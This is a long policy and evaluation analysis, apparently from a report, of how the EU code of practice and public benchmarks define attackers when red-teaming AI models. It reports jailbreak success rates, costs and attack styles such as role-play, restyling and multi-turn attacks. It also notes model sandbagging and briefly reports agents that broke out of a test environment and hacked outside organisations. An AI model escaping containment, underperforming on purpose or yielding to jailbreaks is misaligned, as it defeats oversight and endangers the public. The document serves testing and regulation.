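Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the duty to do adversarial testing. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose a systemic risk.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

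Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to add detail to the EU AI Act, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the duties in Article 55.

Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act. This gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55 reserves for future European standards. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow every step and still have to defend its choice of attacker.

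### From a scenario to an attacker

A signatory first adopts a general framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market.

The signatory then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Some public benchmarks have since adopted these four as categories. The signatory must also consider a longer list that includes public mental health and critical infrastructure. This range is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it still excludes harms as small as a single rude or careless answer.

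For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios in which the harm could occur, works out the paths that could lead to it, and estimates its probability and severity, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate". This is a form of threat modelling, but the drafters call it risk modelling because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

The rule on scenarios is a single sentence requiring them to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The provider therefore decides who the attacker is, and the later steps refer back to that decision.

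### How hard the evaluators must try

A model may be able to do more than it shows in a simple test. Evaluators can draw out its full ability by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training, a process called elicitation. Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Evaluators must minimise the risk of missing an ability and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

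Evaluators must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain a model, the evaluators have to retrain it too. Matching a beginner with a chat window takes almost no effort, but the state-of-the-art requirement still applies.

The chapter says evaluators should have either a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or an equivalent qualification. They should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. It gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and finishing its report. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and a team with tests ready to run may need less time.

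### When a bad result should stop a release

The framework must divide each of the four compulsory risks into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the result would be acceptable.

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

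Adversarial testing is therefore part of a condition for release, and Appendix 3.3 comes close to a rule on how much it should count. The more a signatory's decision depends on its safeguards, the more broadly and deeply it must test them under attack. Light testing is enough for a model that can't help a chemist even with every safeguard off, because a jailbreak would change little. But when the unprotected model performs like an expert, the case for release depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and therefore on how well they withstand testers' attempts to break them.

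The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker retrains the model. It also requires signatories to consider how they release the model. Refusals should therefore count for very little in an open-weight model if anyone can train them away.

The chapter doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A hijacked agent that deletes one programmer's files is not a systemic risk, but an attack that spread through thousands of agents could be. Anthropic's high rates for hidden instructions in coding tasks may therefore have little effect on whether a model is acceptable under the code, even though they matter a lot to customers.

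### Numbers for thieves, none for jailbreakers

The chapter does not set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of hours or an attack budget that safeguards must withstand. Its figures mostly concern procedure, such as deadlines and the number of sample transcripts.

The one exception is the theft of model weights. Signatories must protect the weights against outside attackers, among others. The glossary describes non-state outside attackers as having the skill of about ten experienced security professionals, several months, up to €1 million and a substantial hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

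The drafters could have described a jailbreaker in the same way, as Clymer and colleagues did for their hypothetical developer. Instead, what counts as "sufficiently robust" under the code depends on which attacker the provider chooses.

### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders, in addition to the company's own staff, to evaluate the model. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. They need expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The company must give them adequate access and time. It may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

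A company can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different scenario, and it must score no higher on quick tests of ability, apart from minor increases that don't raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

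This is reasonable for a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already examined. But the reference model doesn't have to have gone through the code's process if it was on the market before July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, which the drafters mention among the most advanced models of that time, could qualify.

The exemption's bigger weakness is that the required tests measure capability, while the comparison of safeguards covers only "known" differences. A less capable model can also be much easier to jailbreak, as OpenAI found when it tested biology jailbreaks on GPT-6 Luna and the more capable GPT-6 Astra. A company that hadn't run such a test could truthfully report no known difference, and no outsider would have to check.

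The second exemption applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A small provider with an unusual model may need this exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to justify using it because they already work with several testing firms.

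### What goes into a Model Report

The signatory sets out its case in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The code doesn't require the Office to approve the report before release.

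The report must include all test results relevant to the risks, how the evaluators ran and scored the tests, what access and resources they had, and any available reports from outsiders. It must also compare the risk when the safeguards are on to the risk from the fully elicited model, which would show how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what jailbreak result would have delayed a launch, but the AI Office could come close to learning this from the list.

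For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the Office can check whether the prompts were harmful and whether the judge scored the answers sensibly. Five is a small number for that purpose, because if the judge had misclassified 10% of the answers, five random samples would contain no mistake 59% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples.

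Companies must update the report if something significantly undermines their reasoning, such as a serious incident or a much better testing method. For their most capable models, they must generally submit a new version at least every six months. When a company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### A chemical weapon scenario from start to finish

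Suppose a company has a new model that is good at chemistry. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company's scenario is a chemistry graduate who works alone, has €20,000 and three months, and wants to make a toxic weapon. It estimates that five such people a year would try in the EU. With books, search engines and other tools, 1% of them would succeed. With the new model and no safeguards, 3% would. The model's uplift is therefore two percentage points, and the expected number of extra attacks is

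5 × (3% − 1%) = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years.

To support the 3% figure, evaluators give the version with the fewest safeguards every tool the graduate could plausibly use and test it on harmless stand-in tasks. The score puts the model in the second of the company's three tiers. Under its framework, the company can release a second-tier model only if the safeguards keep the extra risk below one attack every 50 years.

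Eight chemists then each spend 40 hours trying to get the dangerous help from the complete system, and one succeeds. If one real attacker in eight also succeeded, there would be one extra attack every 80 years, which is within the limit. But eight people are a small sample, and at 95% confidence the true share could be as high as 47%, which would mean one extra attack every 21 years. A company that takes the safety margin seriously can't release the model on that evidence.

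The developer repairs the weakness and hires 14 new testers, none of whom succeeds. The true share of testers who would succeed could still be as high as 19%, which is only just good enough.

| Basis for the estimate | Attackers who get through | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 10 years |
| First test, as observed | 12.5% | 80 years |
| First test, upper limit | 47% | 21 years |
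| Test after the repair, upper limit | 19% | 52 years |
| Attackers can download a working jailbreak | 100% | 10 years |

In the Model Report, the company describes the scenario, its estimates, the tier, and the results with and without safeguards. It gives the testers' qualifications, hours and access, includes both rounds of testing, and attaches the sample transcripts. It explains why it used the upper limits. It also lists the publication of a universal jailbreak among the conditions that would undermine its case.

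The last row of the table shows why that condition matters. In the company's scenario, a graduate has to find a jailbreak alone. A graduate who could copy an expert's jailbreak would face almost no barrier. Both scenarios are plausible, but only the first leads to a release.

The code doesn't require this arithmetic. The company could have described the risk as "unlikely" and "severe" and explained its reasons in words, but an official would then have found it much harder to see which assumption the decision depended on.

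### Who signed and who didn't

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies whose models probably fall outside the Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is partly a response to the code.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Dropping its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions probably didn't conflict with that commitment, because the chapter requires measurable tiers of ability and no limit on answers. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, so officials may have seen numerical thresholds that xAI's public version lacks.

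Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, CSET reported. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are all absent from the Commission's list of signatories. Any of them that provides a model with systemic risk in the EU still has the duties in Article 55, and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. CSET expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour that requires, so officials may still compare a non-signatory's tests with the code.

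### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

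The power to evaluate is the most relevant here because it lets the Office choose the attacker when it tests a model. Doing that well requires staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

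The most prominent case concerns tests that went wrong. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude also attacked three organisations during testing that summer. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

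The Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission has asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

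On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. However, Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

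These cases concern how safely a company must run its tests. No published enforcement step has yet been based on how easily someone can jailbreak a model. But the two subjects are connected, because the code requires evaluators to bring out dangerous abilities as fully as they can, and a test that does this well needs strong containment.

### How much the public can see

Very little of a Model Report has to become public. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. They don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe" model. The Act also requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

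The summary need only describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. It could omit who carried out the attacks, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded, and still comply with the code. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. California's SB 53, which requires summaries for each new frontier model, may lead to more public disclosure even though it requires less testing.

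Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of a successful jailbreak would help other attackers. But they could publish the number of testers, their budget and the share who succeeded without revealing the method.

If signatories honour the code's terms for outside evaluators, readers may learn more about a model's weaknesses from them than from the official summary. The code lets evaluators who test a model before release keep control over publishing their findings. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the least protected version, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

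### Current tests or easy attackers

A fixed pass mark would probably have gone out of date quickly. Within about a year of the law's adoption, the code's drafters were asking the Commission to revise the Act's fixed 10^25 threshold. Attack methods change even faster. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the first Shade attacker but very few by the stronger one. It would have passed under a law that set a 5% limit on successful attacks and specified the first attacker.

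The code avoids this by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what most companies accept as best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. When a better attacker appears, the duty becomes more demanding without a change in the law.

CSET points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but must define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't quietly relax them just before a launch. But the code doesn't require companies to fix their attack scenarios in the framework. A company could keep its tiers unchanged and still get the result it wants by assuming that the attacker is less skilled, has less money or gives up sooner.

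The chapter limits this to some extent. Its definition of weapons risk covers both making an attack possible for more people and making one more damaging, so a company that considered only beginners would leave out half of the definition. The requirement for state-of-the-art testing also applies whoever the attacker is. A company that assumes unskilled attackers must therefore still test to that standard, but it could watch experts break its safeguards in six hours and find the risk acceptable, on the grounds that the people in its scenario would never manage it.

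That conclusion may be correct, but someone outside the company needs to check it. Uuk reports that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office could begin by defining a minimum jailbreaker for each of the four compulsory risks, specifying their skill, budget and access to other people's jailbreaks. Companies could test against stronger attackers but not weaker ones. The definitions would become outdated too, but the drafters have already recommended reviewing the code about every two years.

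## Public benchmarks and independent ratings

Several outside groups have already defined an attacker, published the definition and run the same attacks on models from competing developers. The EU code leaves these steps to each company. Three such projects appeared in 2026. MLCommons measures how much known jailbreaks raise a model's rate of unsafe answers. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark reports how often harmful requests succeed after someone rewrites them in an unfamiliar style.

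### The same request with and without an attack

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October, compares a model's answers to 264 plain harmful requests, or seeds, with its answers to jailbroken versions of the same requests. The seeds are split evenly across eleven categories, with 24 in each. The benchmark assumes an attacker who sends one message, sees only the reply and can't adjust the message after a refusal. The attacker knows nothing about the model's weights, system prompt or filters.

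Maple and colleagues score the result as a resilience gap:

gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack.

Across eight open-weight models, the share of safe answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35%. The table gives the unsafe answers for four of the categories.

| Category | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
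| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models most reliably refused plain requests about violence and weapons, but jailbreaks weakened refusals most in those same two categories. Testing only plain requests would have made them look the safest. The rates for plain requests are rough, since with 24 seeds and eight models, 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192.

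A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. One that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time without an attack and 32% with one has a gap of two points, while one that goes from 1% to 9% has a gap of eight. MLCommons therefore also grades each model by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a fixed reference model. Half the reference rate or less earns "Very Good", and three times the rate or more earns "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of 0.1% unsafe answers. On the 264 plain seeds, a model can meet that limit only by giving no unsafe answers, and with so few prompts its true rate could still be 1.1%.

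The overall figure of 18.65% also averages over attacks of very different strength. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several other kinds did so only 12% to 15% of the time. An attacker who knows this will use role-play, so the overall figure understates their likely success rate.

The choice of seed prompts pushes the plain rate up. MLCommons kept only prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models, then preferred those that most of the twelve had handled safely. This leaves room for a jailbreak to raise the failure rate, but it also means 11.08% is not the failure rate for plain harmful requests in general.

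The program that judges the answers is a bigger problem. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag about 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark's reported rate of unsafe answers is only 18.65%. The judge must have done better on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled set, but nobody knows by how much. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, and withhold each model's results by category until they can attach margins of error.

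### Models that did better under attack

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have missed harmful content in an unusual format. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart.

Other tests of the same models make it unlikely that they are simply hard to break. The table's right-hand column uses the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark for the first two models and FAR.AI's separate stress test for DeepSeek.

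| Model | MLCommons gap | Success of other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Negative | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.3 points | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Negative | 98–100% |

The way MLCommons prepared its attacks may explain part of the contrast. It took published techniques, some several years old, and chose the settings that worked best against three models, including the old Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Newer models may have learned to refuse such prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B was also one of the three small models among the eight in the final test. Because MLCommons chose settings that worked against it, the small models' average gap of about 21 points may be slightly too high.

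The benchmark also leaves out attacks that develop over several messages. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2.74%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 (24.68%, compared with 11.16%).

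Leaving out conversations probably makes most models look more robust than they are, and it can also change their order. The effect varies by model, so MLCommons figures are not all too low by the same factor. In Cisco's multi-turn test, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 points, but the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. Cisco found that settings matter too, as Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning turned on.

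### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI measures a model's safeguards by how much money an attacker would need to break them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tested four leading closed models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

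An attack had to pass three rounds. It first faced eight requests in each domain and had to succeed on half of them, then on half of 24 new ones. In the last round, it counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the domain's 72 requests. This definition is looser than the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which requires a routine that works on any question.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
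|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. A model's responses to plain requests indicate little about its vulnerability to such attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered only one of the 360 requests without a jailbreak, even when the testers asked each one ten times, yet nearly half of the expert's attacks worked reliably against it in at least one domain.

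The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of a first success:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a query costs two cents. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops those that fail more than half, and tests each survivor on 95 more, for a total of 103, to be fairly sure that it is universal. If 10% survive the first check, a candidate takes 17.5 queries on average. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 queries to find one, which cost $17.50. The correction raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, since a model with a single weakness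 is harder to break than a model with many. If it doubled the cost, the attacker would pay $35. All of these numbers are invented except the eight and the 103.

FAR.AI's own estimates depend heavily on the domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
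| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result when it claims that an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model, even with an expert's help.

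Filters are probably the main reason for the zeros in biology. Grok's service blocked over 80% of the plain biology requests before they reached the model, and Gemini's blocked nearly all. But the judge may have contributed, because it missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67%, short of the 75% mark. The share must have varied somewhat, since ten attacks reached the mark in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than those for cyber, where the judge missed 11% of successful jailbreaks.

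### What $14,200 means

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, calculated for cases in which the search found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that someone who searches in the same way would have to spend at least that much to find it. The bound for biology is the same on all four models, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected in biology than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected than Grok.

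The more than hundredfold difference in cost therefore comes from comparing estimates for the weak models with a minimum for the strong ones. The difference could be far greater for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's method, and far smaller for one who uses a better method. A thousand failures with randomly chosen combinations suggest that at most about 0.3% of all possible combinations work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 could still work.

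All the attacks were also static, though some included scripted follow-up messages. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run on this scale, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Within weeks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's experts had found others, often within hours. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, but a buyer shouldn't treat "over $14,200" as the minimum a skilled attacker would have to spend.

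The dollar figures also have the weakness of depending on the price of using the model. If a developer halved its prices without changing its safeguards, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would also halve. The formula leaves out the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and any accounts the attacker might lose to bans, so the true cost is higher for most people. These omissions affect the ranking less, because FAR.AI used the same toolkit on every model. The ranking also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the formula's assumptions.

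### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has turned the test into a rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The list covers the same kinds of jailbreak building blocks as the leaderboard and the ways to combine them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard, and a good average elsewhere cannot make up for that.

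Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, and monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described in public, which makes it hard to dismiss as unrealistic but also keeps it low. FAR.AI says explicitly that a model that meets it may still be insecure. The EU code's definition of "state of the art" sets a higher standard.

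Neither the standard nor the leaderboard tests harmless requests. Fable 5's service blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before they reached the model. That is an excellent result on these tests, but a service that blocked every chemistry request would do equally well in chemistry.

### The same aims in another style

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, started from MLCommons' public prompts and had a language model rewrite them in literary and scholarly styles while keeping the harmful aim. Their attacker sends a single message, knows nothing about the target and doesn't tailor the prompt to it. Across 31 models, the original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the restyled benchmark 55.75%. (The body of the paper gives 55.14% for the restyled prompts alone, a difference too small to matter.)

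Restyling therefore multiplied the success rate by more than fourteen, while the known jailbreaks in MLCommons' own test less than doubled it. Different models, judges and seeds account for some of the difference. The judges in the restyling study were instructed to call an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain, which probably raised its rates. But a gap would also be expected if models had learned to recognise familiar jailbreaks better than the harmful aims behind them.

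Results varied widely around the average from developer to developer. Restyled prompts worked on Anthropic's models 16.73% of the time and on several other developers' models more than 65% of the time. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Galisai and colleagues also sort their 15 categories of harm into three of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess. They leave out the fourth, loss of human control.

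| Risk in the EU code | Categories counted under it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Indiscriminate weapons | 57.47% |
| Cyber offence | Intellectual property and privacy violations | 56.46% |
| Harmful manipulation | The other twelve, including violent crime, self-harm and financial advice | 54.71% |

Only the first row fits its label reasonably well. The row labeled as large-scale cyberattacks includes copying a protected text, and the one labeled as manipulation of a whole population includes giving one person bad financial advice. The first row also averages results from very different models. The restyled weapons prompts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded 90.7% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2.

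The paper concludes that probably no provider's results would guarantee compliance with the EU's robustness requirements. The results can't show whether a provider complies, because the code sets no maximum attack success rate, but they give an official good reason to ask a company whether it has tested requests in unfamiliar styles.

### A gap, a price and a rate

Two hypothetical models illustrate how differently these measures weight the same failures. Both refuse every plain request, and testers try eleven jailbreaks on each. One jailbreak always works against the first model, and the other ten never do. Against the second model, every jailbreak works on one request in eleven. Under attack, both models give unsafe answers 9.1% of the time, a resilience gap of 9.1 points.

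An attacker who finds the right jailbreak can get the first model to comply with every request. FAR.AI's method would give the first model a low price, because the search ends at the first universal jailbreak, but it would find no universal jailbreak to price on the second. The first model's restyled rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the style happened to match its one weakness.

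The gap between a model's safety scores with and without a jailbreak is most useful to an engineer checking whether a known technique still works, because the underlying request stays the same. But it gives a catastrophic jailbreak no more weight than a few minor lapses. The failure rate on requests rewritten in a different style has the same flaw, though it can show that safety training hasn't carried over to unfamiliar wording.

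A price is more useful for a release decision, because a developer can compare it with the budget of the attacker it is worried about. If that attacker has €20,000, like the chemist in the example above, safeguards that cost $102 to break offer almost no protection. The comparison is much less informative for the models where the search found nothing, because a lower bound of $14,200 is below this attacker's budget and so can't establish that the safeguards would hold.

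A newer index, launched on 1 December and presented in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), again uses averaging, combining one adversarial test with four public evaluations. If all five tests counted equally, a model that failed the entire adversarial test could still earn four-fifths of the maximum score. Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, the index rewards answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services. It tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, on the reasonable assumption that a motivated attacker would run them that way.

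### Who uses the results

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* says the consortium's benchmarks guide developers and buyers and support standards bodies and governments. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems, but doesn't name any government that does. The EU and state rules described above don't require any of the three measures.

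MLCommons' benchmark isn't ready for that role, and a company can't use version 0.5 or 1.0 to choose between Claude and ChatGPT. Maple and colleagues call version 1.0 a design study, and its judge makes more mistakes than they had aimed for. They plan to move towards operational use in the next phase. The benchmark also covers only open-weight models so far, partly because the terms of closed services may forbid adversarial testing. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* describes the earlier version, for which MLCommons tested 39 models. No model's score under jailbreaks matched its ordinary safety rating, but MLCommons removed the models' names from the results.

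Developers report some outside measures. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, and SpaceXAI publishes a StrongREJECT score, but none of them has published a rule that makes release depend on such a score. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, proposed a scale in November for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale covers capability gain, scope and ease of use. It can help a company decide how urgently to fix a reported jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how hard the next one will be to find.

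The outside groups aren't fully independent of the industry. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the MLCommons benchmark, and NVIDIA and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis develop the list of risks behind its index. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. These ties give the groups access and expertise, and they haven't stopped FAR.AI from publishing embarrassing results about Google and SpaceXAI. They are still a reason to specify the attacker and the scoring rules in writing before the test begins.

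Ratings also go out of date quickly. All four models in FAR.AI's main comparison have since had successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the newer ones, and puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. To rely on a rating, a regulator would need testers to update it with every release, using attacks that developers haven't seen. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for that reason, but lets authorised auditors inspect them.

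## How the assumed attackers differ and whether the results can be combined

The practices differ in who the attacker is, which safeguards are on, what the testers count, and how the result affects a release. The table compares the main practices.

| Practice | What the attacker wants | Access and budget | Safeguards around the model | Unit counted | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful requests | A harmful answer | One message or one conversation | Off, apart from a system prompt in some runs | Response or conversation | No pass mark |
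| Anthropic, coding agents | Control of somebody else's agent | Planted text, 200 attempts per scenario | Blocking classifiers on, injection probes off and then on | Attempt, and scenario broken | No pass mark |
| OpenAI, adaptive jailbreaks | A harmful answer | Several turns of chat, *n* attacks | Off | Set of *n* attacks, failed if one works | No published threshold |
| OpenAI, whole system | Help with severe harm | Inside knowledge, some 200,000 hours of computing | On | Jailbreak found or not | Evidence for the leaders' judgement |
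| SpaceXAI | A harmful answer | Known jailbreaks | On | Response | Part of an overall judgement |
| Google | A harmful answer | Not given | Not given | Change from an earlier model | Separate framework for severe risks |
| UK AISI | Reliable help with severe misuse | Inside knowledge, no bans, hours of expert work | On | Time to a universal jailbreak | Repairs by the developer, no veto |
| CAISI, DeepSeek models | A harmful answer | One well-known jailbreak | Off for downloaded models | Request | None |
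| US Commerce Department, Fable 5 | Hacking ability for foreign intelligence | One reported technique | On | One bypass | Withdrawal for 19 days |
| State laws | Catastrophic harm | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Fines for broken promises |
| EU code of practice | Any of four severe harms, or others the provider identifies | Provider's scenario | On and off | Provider's choice | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
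| Maple and colleagues | A harmful answer | One message with a known jailbreak | None | Response, as a gap | None |
| Timm and colleagues | Reliable help with weapons or cyberattacks | 1,500 attacks built from a fixed toolkit | On | Universal jailbreak, priced in dollars | None, but a proposed minimum standard |

### Strong attackers seldom produce a rate

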